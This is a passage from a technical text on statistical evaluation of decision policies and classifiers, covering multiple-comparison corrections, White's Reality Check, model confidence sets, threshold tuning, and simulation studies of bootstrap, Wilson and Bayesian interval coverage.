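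When several policies are compared, the lowest observed cost also tends to underestimate that policy's true cost. If ten equally good policies have independent errors, the lowest of their observed costs is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true cost. With policy A's standard error of 0.103, that is 0.16 per case. The selected policy's 95% interval would contain its true cost in only 78% of test sets (0.975¹⁰), because it misses whenever any of the ten observed costs is more than 1.96 standard errors too low.

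Estimates for policies tested on the same items are usually correlated, which reduces both problems. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 1.54√(1 − ρ) standard errors.

| Correlation between the ten estimates | Chance of at least one false finding | Average luck of the winner | Multiplier for 95% confidence in all ten intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
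| 0 | 40% | 1.54 SE | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.09 SE | 2.72 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 0.49 SE | 2.38 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 1.96 |

The costs of policies A and B had a correlation of 0.74. Among ten policies with costs this correlated, the one with the lowest measured cost would appear to cost about 0.08 less per case than it really does.

Differences from a shared benchmark are correlated because each one includes the benchmark's sampling error. If all the policies, including the benchmark, have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, two differences have covariance (1 − r)σ² and each has variance 2(1 − r)σ². Their correlation is therefore 0.5 whatever r is. Pairing makes each interval narrower, but here it leaves the chance of a false finding at 29%. The chance is lower when the candidates resemble one another more than they resemble the benchmark, for example when they are ten versions of one deferral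 rule.

### Simultaneous intervals from shared resamples

An analyst does not have to know these correlations. If every policy is evaluated on the same resamples, the replicates already contain them. For K comparisons with observed differences θ̂₁ to θ̂_K, the steps are:

1. Draw B resamples and compute all K differences on each one.
2. Take the standard deviation of each comparison's replicates as its standard error, SE_k.
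3. For each resample, record the largest standardized deviation, max over k of |θ*_k − θ̂_k| / SE_k.
4. Let c be the 95th percentile of these B maxima.
5. Report θ̂_k ± c × SE_k for every comparison.

In 95% of resamples, every difference is within c standard errors of its observed value. To the extent that resampling imitates collecting new test sets, all K intervals contain their true values together in about 95% of those test sets. If the items are clustered, step 1 draws whole clusters and the other steps stay the same.

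If policy B had been one of ten candidates with a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons, c would be about 2.72. The interval for its cost difference would widen from (−0.54, −0.26) to (−0.59, −0.21), which still excludes zero. The accuracy gain from the 20 hospitals was 6.0 points, with a clustered standard error of 2.2 points. With so few hospitals, the multiplier for ten comparisons is about 3.0, so the interval would widen from (1.4, 10.6) to (−0.6, 12.6) points and include zero.

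Dividing by the standard error in step 3 keeps the noisiest comparison from determining the width of every interval. Suppose one candidate's difference has a standard error of 0.20 and the rest have 0.07. Without the division, every interval would extend at least 0.39 on either side of its estimate, and policy B's interval would almost reach zero. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, recommend this standardization when feasible.

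Testing in steps also increases power. After the first round, the analyst removes the policies found to differ from the benchmark and recomputes c from the rest. If seven of ten test statistics exceed the first c of 2.72, the remaining three have to exceed only 2.35. The chance of any false finding stays at about 5%, because a policy that truly doesn't differ from the benchmark can be wrongly flagged only while it is still among the comparisons used to compute c.

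### The Reality Check

Economists met this problem early because they test thousands of forecasting rules on one history of prices. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a bootstrap test of whether the best rule found in a search is really better than a benchmark. Let d̄_k be the average gain of rule k over the benchmark on n items. The test statistic is

V = max over k of √n d̄_k,

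and each resample, shared by all the rules, gives

V* = max over k of √n (d̄*_k − d̄_k).

Subtracting d̄_k gives every rule the same expected performance as the benchmark under resampling, so V* measures how good the best rule would look by luck alone. The p-value is the share of V* values at least as large as V.

White applied the test to 758 days of returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Choosing three predictors at a time from 29 technical indicators gave 3,654 models. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark based on the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as though it were the only model, and 0.204 under the Reality Check.

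The simplest correction for multiple tests multiplies 0.0036 by 3,654, which gives a p-value of 1 after capping. The Reality Check gives roughly the p-value that 60 independent models would have produced, because models that share indicators make similar forecasts. The figure of 60 is rough because White drew only 500 resamples, so a p-value of 0.0036 depends on about two of them.

Because daily returns may be related to one another, White used the stationary bootstrap, a block bootstrap with blocks of random length. After drawing a day, the computer takes the following day with probability 1 − q and jumps to a random day with probability q, so blocks average 1/q days. White set q to 0.5, so blocks averaged two days. Setting q to 1 gives the ordinary bootstrap.

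The test needs little storage because adding a rule requires only the current V and its replicates. Research groups that agree on the random draws could extend one search without sharing their models. On a public benchmark, this would let each group count the others' attempts, which it cannot do alone.

The Reality Check does not standardize the gains, so one erratic rule can hide a reliable improvement by another. It also treats every rule as exactly equal to the benchmark, which makes the test too conservative when many of the rules are clearly worse. In simulations that White cites, the test was usually but not always conservative.

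### The model confidence set

A significant Reality Check shows that some rule beats the benchmark, but not which of the leading rules is best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, dispense with the benchmark and look for a set of policies that contains the best one with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, one version works as follows:

1. Start with all the policies.
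2. Subtract the average cost over the remaining policies from each policy's own cost, and divide by the standard error of this difference. Take the largest value.
3. Use shared resamples, centred as in the Reality Check, to find how large this value would be if all the remaining policies were equally good.
4. If the observed value is above the 95th percentile, remove the policy that produced it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and report the policies that remain.

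This procedure stops at the first test that is not significant, which keeps errors from accumulating as they normally would over repeated tests. In large samples, it removes the inferior policies before any of the best ones. It can then wrongly remove a best policy only if the first test among the remaining, equally good policies gives a false rejection, which has a 5% chance of happening.

Poor data leave many models in the set. In one simulation, Hansen and colleagues compared ten models, nine of which were worse than the best by 0.2 standard deviations of the loss. Removing all nine took about 800 observations. They regard a large set as an honest result, but it isn't evidence that the remaining models are equally good.

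Correlation between the models' losses helps here for the same reason that pairing does. In another simulation with 250 observations, 100 models had expected losses spread evenly over 0.63 standard deviations. The 90% confidence set kept 32 models on average when their losses were uncorrelated and 8 when the correlation was 0.95. When all 100 models were equally good, the set contained all of them in 87% to 88% of trials, close to the intended 90%. The bootstrap in these simulations drew blocks of two consecutive observations.

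### Holm's correction and the false discovery rate

Two older corrections need only a list of p-values. Holm's method sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares only the earlier results significant. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares every result up to that rank significant. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

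Suppose ten comparisons have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.045, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Seven are significant without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. An analyst screening policies for further testing can tolerate a few false positives and might prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg list. White chose the stricter standard because the aim was to select and use the apparently best model, and a low average error rate across the other policies doesn't help someone who deploys only one.

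The evalci library offers both corrections and applies them to every pair of models. Chandrahas used it on the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction over the 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. All eight gaps would have been significant without a correction, since a normal approximation from the same accuracies gives uncorrected p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03 for these three.

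The correction has to cover all 36 pairs, even though only eight are of interest, because the data determined which models were neighbours and any of the 36 pairs could have been among the eight. The other five gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, the smallest value that 9,999 random shuffles can give after multiplication by 36. A long list of comparisons therefore needs more resamples than a single comparison.

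Holm's method is a good choice when only p-values are available. If the result on each item is available, an analyst can do better with shared resamples, because Holm's method does not use the correlation between comparisons. The gain is small for ten comparisons with a correlation of 0.5, where the first multiplier falls from 2.81 to 2.72, but much larger for thousands of similar rules like White's.

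### Thresholds tuned on the test items

Trying many thresholds on the test set and keeping the one with the lowest cost is also a choice among many policies, even if the final table contains only one. The ordinary bootstrap holds the chosen threshold fixed, so its interval leaves out the variation from tuning and is centred on a cost that is probably too low.

Refitting the threshold inside each resample includes the variation from tuning but does not remove all the optimism. Suppose that ten thresholds are equally good and their estimated costs have independent errors of one standard error. The lowest estimated cost on the test set is then, on average, 1.54 standard errors too low. Each resample adds new errors of the same size to the old ones, so the spread between thresholds grows by a factor of √2 and the lowest estimate is now 2.18 standard errors too low on average. The replicates are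 therefore centred 0.64 standard errors below the observed cost. Using this shift to correct the observed cost removes only 41% of the optimism, and reporting the uncorrected percentiles moves the interval further from the true cost.

A better version chooses the threshold on each resample, then scores it on both that resample and the original test set. In this case, the average difference between the two scores is 1.09 standard errors, or 71% of the optimism. The difference does not include the rest because each resample is drawn from the original test set, so that set is not new data for the chosen threshold.

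A separate tuning set, like the 200 cases on which Nandakishore fitted thresholds, avoids the problem. Setting aside 200 of the 1,000 cases for tuning would increase the standard error by 12%. Cross-fitting avoids this increase by dividing the cases into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a threshold fitted on the other four. The result measures the tuning procedure applied to four-fifths of the data, rather than any one threshold. Either split has to keep each cluster together, or a threshold could be tuned and tested on cases from the same hospital.

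### A study that refits its thresholds

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* by Rafe and Das (2026) includes all these designs. It is about automated decision gates, points in a program where a model chooses between fixed options and defers to a person or a stronger model when its confidence is below a threshold. For accepted shares and gains from combining models, Rafe and Das drew 1,000 cluster-bootstrap resamples and refitted the thresholds in each.

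In one test, Jev, a commercial decision model, sorted 600 requests into 150 categories. With a threshold meant to keep errors among accepted answers to 5%, it accepted 92% of the requests. If the threshold were fixed, the usual formula for a proportion would give an interval of about 90% to 94%. Refitting the threshold gave an interval of 81% to 97%, almost four times as wide. Most of the uncertainty about how many requests Jev would accept therefore came from choosing the threshold.

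Their comparison of in-sample and held-out thresholds shows that an interval can miss the held-out result even with refitting. On 2,000 workflow decisions from 400 cases, Kev-9B, an open decision model, could accept 12% of decisions at a 5% error rate when they chose its threshold on those same decisions. The interval with refitting was 9% to 21%, but a threshold chosen on separate data accepted only 2%. That threshold was too strict, since it let through no errors, so the drop does not reflect only optimism in the in-sample result. Jev's held-out threshold was too lenient. It accepted 17% of the workflow decisions, compared with 13% for the in-sample threshold, but 5.8% of the accepted decisions were wrong. An in-sample threshold cannot exceed the error target on the test set, because the analyst chose it to meet the target there.

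A held-out threshold still offers no guarantee about future errors, so Rafe and Das also used Learn-then-Test, which fixes 50 candidate thresholds in advance and tests each one on calibration data. To have 90% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps errors to 5%, each test must be significant at the 0.002 level (0.10/50). A threshold that accepts no wrong answers passes only if it accepts at least 122 calibration decisions. Jev then accepted 53% of the requests instead of 93%, and 0.9% of those it accepted were wrong. The guarantee is weaker for the workflow decisions, because the binomial test assumes that decisions are independent, but five came from each case.

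The study also combined pairs of models, with a cheap one passing its doubtful cases to a more expensive one. One pair got eight more requests right than Jev, a gain of 1.3 points, at 43% of Jev's cost. The interval for that gain ran from −0.7 to 2.8 points, so Rafe and Das conclude that the pair equals Jev in accuracy rather than exceeds it.

They also declined to tune how they presented the options to the models. Changing the format raised one open model's accuracy on the requests by 6.8 points, putting it above Jev's. They reported this as a sensitivity check and kept the original format in the main tables because they had fixed it before seeing any results.

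### When unadjusted intervals are acceptable

Rafe and Das applied Holm's correction when they compared each model's accuracy with Jev's, but did not adjust the intervals for combined models. Two of the 28 intervals in their main table of combinations exclude zero, both for a loss of 0.2 points, or one request in 600. One or two intervals like this would not be surprising even if no combination had a real effect. Readers can judge this only because Rafe and Das listed every combination in the table and stated in its note that the intervals are unadjusted.

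There is a good case for leaving intervals unadjusted in exploratory work. An adjusted interval depends on what else the analyst chose to compare, so the same data on policies A and B would give a wider interval in a paper that compared more policies. Adjustment also makes real differences harder to find. A test set large enough to detect a certain difference 80% of the time in a single comparison would detect it only 53% of the time with the multiplier of 2.72, and restoring the original interval width would take nearly twice as many items. For someone deciding which policies to study further, overlooking a good one may be a worse mistake than following up on a poor one.

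The case for unadjusted intervals depends on readers knowing how many comparisons the analyst made, including those left out of the table. It also fails once someone uses the table to pick a winner, because the winner's interval is then subject to the selection described above. Even then, unadjusted results are useful as a first filter. White points out that if the p-value is already large when the best model is treated as the only one tested, the Reality Check is unnecessary because it can only make the p-value larger. If the unadjusted result looks convincing, the analyst can either adjust it or test the chosen policy once on new cases, where an ordinary 95% interval is enough.

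## Simulations in which the true value is known

Theory describes how an interval behaves as the test set grows, but an analyst has one test set of a fixed size. To find out how well an interval method works at that size, researchers simulate a population whose true value they know, draw thousands of test sets of that size from it, compute an interval from each, and count how often the intervals contain the true value.

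### How a coverage simulation works

The steps are:

1. Choose a population and compute the target quantity from it.
2. Draw a test set of n items from the population.
3. Compute a 95% interval from this test set alone, as an analyst would.
4. Record whether the interval contains the target quantity and how wide it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of intervals that contain the target quantity is the estimated coverage.

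The bootstrap takes place inside step 3, so the computer draws test sets from the population and then resamples each one. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 test sets and 9,999 resamples from each, or about 100 million resamples for a single model, metric and sample size. Their whole study took about 250,000 hours of computing time.

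A coverage estimated from R simulated test sets has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/R), where c is the true coverage. Near 95% coverage, the 95% margin of error is ±1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test sets and ±0.4 points with 10,000. A simulated coverage of 94% from 1,000 test sets is therefore compatible with a true coverage of 95%. André and colleagues chose 10,000 test sets to keep the margin below 1 point even if coverage were only 50%. Near 95%, about 1,800 would have been enough to keep it below 1 point.

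For simple counts, simulated coverage can be checked against an exact calculation. If a policy's true accuracy is 95% and the test set has 20 items, the policy gets all 20 right in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of test sets. The percentile interval then has zero width and misses the true value. In another 0.3% of test sets, the policy makes so many errors that the interval lies entirely below 95%, so coverage is 64%. Anglin simulated this case and found 66% for both the percentile bootstrap and the normal formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). With 10 items, exact coverage is 40%, and the simulated figures for the two methods were 38% and 40%.

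High coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true accuracy. When Bowyer and colleagues compared two language models on very few questions, intervals based on the t distribution had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, but some of the t intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

### Average cost and empty cells

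Margineantu and Dietterich set out the bootstrap for misclassification costs in two procedures. BCost gives an interval for one classifier's average cost:

1. Make a table with one cell for each combination of decision and correct answer, and count the test items in each cell.
2. Add a small constant λ to every count, including the zeros, and divide by the new total to get cell probabilities. This is the Laplace correction.
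3. Draw n items with these probabilities and compute their average cost.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and take percentiles.

BDeltaCost does the same for the difference between two classifiers. Each cell is a combination of the correct answer and both classifiers' decisions, and its value is the difference in cost, so the comparison is paired. BCost has 4 cells and BDeltaCost has 8 when there are two possible answers, and they have 100 and 1,000 when there are ten.

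The cell probabilities in this layout do not depend on the costs, so an analyst can store the simulated tables and apply a new cost table to them without rerunning the simulation.

The simulation used 1,000 test sets of 1,000 items each and nine models of how much each type of error costs. The intervals were too narrow without the Laplace correction. With a small correction, their coverage ranged from about 95% to 99.6%.

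When λ is zero, BCost is the ordinary percentile bootstrap, because drawing cells in proportion to their counts is the same as drawing items. The ordinary bootstrap therefore fell short even with 1,000 items. The likely reason is that a cell with no items in the test set has none in any resample, which is also why catastrophic errors are hard to bootstrap.

The correction lets such cells appear, but its effect depends heavily on λ. Suppose again that one type of error costs 1,000 and that policy B made no such error in 1,000 cases. The upper end of the uncorrected interval for its mean cost is 0.95. If λ is 0.01, only 1% of resamples contain such an error, and the upper end barely changes. If λ is 0.1, nearly 10% of resamples contain one, and the upper end rises to about 1.9. If λ is 1, it rises to about 3.9. The test set can't be used to estimate λ because it contains no errors of this type,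 so choosing a value means assuming how common unseen errors are.

Margineantu and Dietterich concluded that their bootstrap works better than a normal interval, because their normal intervals contained the true value in 100% of the test sets and so were too wide. This conclusion is doubtful because both kinds of interval describe the same average cost, and a normal formula that uses the costs of individual items has the same variance as the uncorrected bootstrap. In the 1,000-case example, the two intervals agreed to within 0.01.

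An interval that never misses the true value in 1,000 test sets has a miss rate below about 0.3%, so it must extend roughly three standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. The usual standard error of a mean would not produce intervals this wide with 1,000 items, so the normal intervals in the experiment presumably used a larger one. This could happen if, for example, an analyst computed a separate margin for each cell and added them up. Some bootstrap intervals were almost as wide, since a coverage of 99.6% corresponds to about 2.9 standard errors.

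The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer resampling to a properly computed formula. The improvement in coverage came from the Laplace correction, which an analyst could apply to the formula just as easily by adding the same fractional items to the test set.

### Which bootstrap interval works best

André and colleagues built their populations from real results in medical imaging. Twelve tasks were segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, and twelve were classification. With 19 models for each kind of task, there were 456 pairs of model and task. For each pair, they smoothed the observed results into a continuous distribution, treated it as the population and computed the true value of each metric from it. Most test sets had between 10 and 250 items, though a few simulations went up to 5,000.

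They built populations this way because standard distributions fitted the data badly. For the Dice score, which measures how far a model's outline overlaps the correct one, a statistical test rejected the normal distribution for 54% of the pairs. Earlier simulations mostly used standard distributions, so they may have overestimated or underestimated how well confidence intervals perform on real metrics.

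With only 10 items, every bootstrap interval had less than 95% coverage. For the mean Dice score, typical coverage was 88% to 89% for the bootstrap and 92.5% for an interval based on the t distribution. For accuracy, it was 88% for BCa, 91% for the percentile interval and close to 95% for the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. With 50 or more items, BCa was as reliable as the t interval for mean scores, and the percentile interval was nearly as reliable. For accuracy, the Wilson interval had a meaningful advantage only below about 25 items. At 10 items, the intervals for accuracy were around 50 points wide, so even one with perfect coverage would give little information about the true accuracy.

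The percentile interval was the most dependable across metrics, and the basic interval was nearly always the worst. André and colleagues found that basic intervals were off-centre on average, which is consistent with how these intervals move the longer tail of the replicates to the opposite side.

The basic interval did best in only one of 54 comparisons, which used average precision (a ranking score) averaged over classes. The usual estimate of this score tends to be too high, and reflecting the interval compensates for that. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because the basic interval had no such advantage when they pooled the classes.

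BCa was the best bootstrap method for means when the test set was small and the data skewed. For medians it failed badly, and its coverage fell as the test set grew. This happened because BCa estimates the acceleration by leaving out each item in turn and recomputing the statistic. Leaving out any item from the lower half of the data changes the median in one way, and leaving out any item from the upper half changes it in another. The recomputed medians therefore take at most three distinct values, however large the test set is. If several items are tied at the median, leaving out any one item may not change it, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

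The same problem can affect any statistic that stays unchanged when one item is removed. An analyst who wants an interval for a policy's median review time should therefore use the percentile method. In SciPy, a widely used Python library, the analyst has to select this method explicitly because the bootstrap function uses BCa by default.

Skewness also affected how many items were necessary. In a typical case, the percentile interval reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 items for the mean Dice score and about 75 for a measure of the distance between two outlines. For a quarter of the models and tasks, the distance measure needed about 125. Unlike the Dice score, a distance has no upper limit, so a few very bad outlines can produce a long tail. Differences in skewness accounted for about 48% of the variation in how fast coverage approached 95%. Monetary costs can also have long tails, so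 their intervals are likely to need the larger numbers of items.

André and colleagues also tried intervals with guaranteed coverage. Hoeffding's inequality gives such an interval for the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, with a half-width of 1.358/√n. These intervals were typically more than three times as wide as the percentile intervals. In the 1,000-case example, the cost differences lie between −9 and 1, a range of 10, so the half-width would be 0.43. The interval would run from −0.83 to +0.03, so it would not establish that policy B is cheaper.

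The study simulated one model at a time, so its results do not directly show how well the intervals cover a difference between two models. It also simulated only test sets with independent items. The simulated populations were smoothed versions of real test sets, some of which had little more than 50 items. Smoothing spreads each observed result over nearby values but cannot add kinds of failure that were absent from the original data. Coverage could therefore be worse on real test sets than in the simulations, although three other smoothing methods led to the same conclusions.

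### Why class averages need more items

André and colleagues found that the percentile interval for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 items, while the interval for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Accuracy weights every item equally, whereas balanced accuracy averages the share of correct decisions in each class, so each class has equal weight however few items it has.

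Suppose a test set has 95 items from a common class and 5 from a rare one, and a policy's true accuracy is 90% on both. The standard error is 3.0 points for accuracy and 6.9 points for balanced accuracy, and 95% of the variance of balanced accuracy comes from the five rare items. Balanced accuracy would need more than five times as many items to match the precision of accuracy.

Coverage is worse than one would expect from the standard error. In 59% of such test sets, the policy gets all five rare items right. Its measured accuracy on the rare class is then 100%, so that class adds nothing to the width of the interval, which usually lies entirely above the true value of 90%.

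André and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to pooling, which turns n items with d classes into n × d yes-or-no entries. But the d entries from one item are not independent, so they contain less information than d independent entries would. The scarcity of items in the smallest classes, which they also mention, seems a better explanation. One of their tasks was to detect a skin cancer that appeared in 2% of images. A test set of 50 of these images has a 41% chance of containing no cancer, and the detection rate then cannot be computed.

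With 50 items, all the cases of unusually low coverage for accuracy, and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, came from tasks with uneven classes. The balanced accuracy result is weak evidence of a link, because ten of the twelve tasks had clearly uneven classes, so about 80% of the cases would be expected there by chance.

### Small test sets and Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100% and generated 200 test sets of each size for each accuracy. The percentile bootstrap (10,000 resamples) and the normal formula both had coverage below the stated level. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

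That average depends on how many true accuracies near 0% or 100% the simulation includes, because the formula's coverage varies widely with the true accuracy. By exact calculation, its coverage with 100 independent questions is 94% when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 63% when it is 99%.

The bootstrap's coverage was also below the stated level for F1 and for differences between two models. When both models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage far below that level on the smallest test sets.

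Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian credible intervals. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the results, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at first and the policy gets s of n items right, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

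For a metric such as F1, the analyst adds 1 to each of the four counts (correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections) and uses the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The analyst then draws many sets of outcome probabilities from this distribution, computes F1 for each set, and obtains the interval from those F1 values.

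The same method works for costs. In the 1,000-case example, three cells hold the corrected errors, the needless reviews and the cases with equal costs. A fourth cell, for cases in which the human overrules a correct decision by policy A, is empty and has a cost difference of +11. Adding 1 to each count gives a Bayesian interval of about −0.54 to −0.26 for the difference in mean cost. This is almost the same as the bootstrap interval, because the prior has little effect with 1,000 items and moderate costs.

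In the main simulations, the Bayesian intervals had almost exactly the right coverage at every sample size. An obvious objection is that the simulation drew its true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. Under that condition, the result follows from the definition:

P(interval contains θ) = E[P(interval contains θ | data)] = 0.95.

The analyst constructs the interval so that the inner probability is 95% for every data set, so the average is also 95%, whether there are 3 questions or 3,000. The match therefore confirms that the calculation was correct but is little evidence of how the intervals perform on other populations.

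Bowyer and colleagues addressed the objection by keeping the uniform prior but drawing the true accuracies from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, or fixing them at 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were often too wide for the smallest test sets, but this soon improved with more data. Their coverage was generally at least as high as the normal formula's. These checks largely resolve the objection for a single accuracy that is not too close to 0% or 100%.

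The Bayesian interval can fail for policies that are almost perfect. If a policy gets 20 out of 20 items right, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.88%. A policy with a true accuracy of 99.9% would get all 20 right in 98% of test sets, and the interval would miss the true value each time. It would also miss after a single error, so its coverage would be essentially zero. A highest-density interval, which contains the most plausible 95% of values, avoids this problem because it extends to 100% when the score is perfect.

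The checks for paired comparisons also show a more limited advantage for the Bayesian method. Its intervals had very similar coverage to ordinary paired intervals when the two models had equal true accuracy, and were clearly better only when the models differed more. The prior also assumed an average correlation of one-third between the models. Policies built around the same classifier usually have much more strongly correlated errors, and the checks varied the accuracies but not this correlation.

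The evidence is weakest for clustered questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Even the clustered standard error gave coverage that was too low in small test sets. In their model, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), where d controls how similar the accuracies of different clusters are. They drew d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the intraclass correlation averages about 0.6 and would be 0.1 or less in only about one in 8,000 draws.

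Even when they fixed the true accuracy, they still drew d from this distribution, which was also the prior in the Bayesian model. So the checks do not show how the method performs when clustering is weaker than the prior implies. With few clusters, the data may not outweigh the prior, and the intervals could be much too wide.

### Alternatives for nearly perfect policies

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, needs neither a prior nor resampling. If a policy gets a share p̂ of n independent items right, the interval is

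[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It contains every value of the true accuracy that a simple test would not reject. Its centre lies between p̂ and 50%, roughly where it would be if the analyst had added two correct and two incorrect items to the data.

The Agresti–Coull interval adds those four items and then applies the normal formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is somewhat wide.

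Anglin proposes a similar change to the bootstrap. The analyst adds one correct and one incorrect pseudo-item to the test set and then computes a percentile interval. For F1, the analyst adds one pseudo-item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. This pseudo-count bootstrap is essentially the Laplace correction that Margineantu and Dietterich had already applied to costs, though Anglin presents it as new.

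The following table gives each method's interval after a perfect score on 20 items, with its exact coverage when the true accuracy is 95%.

| Method | Interval after 20 correct out of 20 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 84% to 99.9% | 92% |
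| Clopper–Pearson | 83% to 100% | 98% |
| Agresti–Coull | 81% to 100% | 98% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 86% to 100% | 99.7% |

None of the methods has exactly 95% coverage, because the number of errors can only be a whole number. At this accuracy, three errors in 20 are just enough to make the Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss the true value, while the other corrected intervals still contain it. The methods could rank differently at a slightly different accuracy or sample size. The gap between 64% and the other figures matters much more than the differences among the corrected methods.

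Anglin ran simulations for true accuracies from 50% to 95% and test sets of 10 to 250 items. The pseudo-count bootstrap had coverage of about 95% or more throughout. When the ordinary percentile interval missed the true accuracy, it was usually entirely above it, which made the classifier look better than it was. Adding two pseudo-items of each kind instead of one overcorrected this, so the misses tended to make the classifier look worse than it was.

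BCa was better than the percentile interval in these simulations, but it was still unreliable below 50 items at 90% accuracy and below 75 items at 95% accuracy. This differs slightly from André and colleagues' finding that BCa was worse than the percentile interval for accuracy at 10 items. In both studies, neither interval was good enough with so few items.

For F1, Anglin simulated test sets in which 10% of items were positive. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items, and its coverage was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. The pseudo-count version almost always had coverage close to 95%. A test set of 30 items contains only about three positives, so the number of positives explains these results better than the total number of items.

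The correction can move an interval noticeably. If a classifier has 9 correct detections, 1 false alarm and 1 miss, its F1 is 0.90. Adding one pseudo-item to each cell lowers F1 to 0.83, and the interval is centred near this value. The classifier's reported score should still be 0.90, with a note that the interval includes a correction.

When two policies are compared, the pseudo-items should go into joint cells such as those of BDeltaCost. Each cell in which one policy is right and the other wrong then has an opposite cell, so the correction moves the difference between the policies towards zero. Correcting the two policies separately would lose the pairing.

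The choice of method hardly matters at larger sample sizes. Policy B's gain in accuracy over policy A is a simple proportion, 60 cases in 1,000. The Wilson interval for the gain is 4.7 to 7.6 points, and the normal formula gives 4.5 to 7.5. The methods differ more for the 10 corrections among the 100 cases in group 2, where the Wilson interval is 5.5 to 17.4 points and the normal interval is 4.1 to 15.9.

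### Several texts from each person

Anglin also simulated texts clustered by person. The population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy varied from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. Each simulated test set had between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

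The simulated coverage is close to the coverage calculated from the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 30 texts per person, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.11, or about 4.2. An interval that ignores clustering is too narrow by a factor of √4.2, so its coverage should be about 66%. The ordinary Agresti–Coull interval had about 65% coverage in the simulation. With 3 texts per person, the design effect is 1.2 and the expected coverage is 92%. Anglin found the same coverage for a bootstrap that resampled single texts.

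Accounting for clusters helped, but the best bootstrap depended on the number of texts per person. The following figures are for 20 people with about 30 texts each. Both bootstraps included an extra pseudo-person with one correct and one incorrect text.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |
| Agresti–Coull, adjusted for the design effect | 93.0% |
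| Agresti–Coull, adjusted for the design effect and the number of people | 94.7% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated test sets and has a margin of error of up to 1.7 points. The cluster bootstrap's shortfall is therefore too large to be explained by simulation error, while 94.7% is compatible with 95%.

The hierarchical bootstrap did well here because its two errors happened to cancel. With 20 clusters, a percentile interval is about 9% too narrow, but resampling each person's texts makes the standard error about 10% too large in this design. With 3 texts per person, the error from resampling texts is larger, and Anglin found that the hierarchical intervals were too wide.

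The adjusted Agresti–Coull interval corrects both problems directly. It replaces the number of texts, n, with an effective sample size,

n* = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) × (1.96/t)²,

where m is the average number of texts per person, ρ is the intraclass correlation, and t is the t-distribution multiplier for the number of people. In this simulation, 600 texts from 20 people are worth about 125 independent texts. The same n* works in the Wilson formula.

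Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative to the clustered standard error for such data. These adjusted intervals provide one, but they apply only to proportions. For F1, Anglin recommends the pseudo-count cluster bootstrap when each person has only about three texts, and the hierarchical version when each has many more.

Anglin's recommendation for larger clusters is based on simulations with only one accuracy and one intraclass correlation. For an average cost, a clustered standard error with a t multiplier is safer than the hierarchical bootstrap, whose errors may not cancel again.

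### How many test items are enough

According to all four studies, the ordinary percentile bootstrap is unreliable with a few dozen items, but they suggest different minimum sizes. André and colleagues found 94% coverage for accuracy with about 50 items, while Bowyer and colleagues found that coverage was still too low at 100, and Margineantu and Dietterich found the same at 1,000. Much of the difference comes from how rare the important events were.

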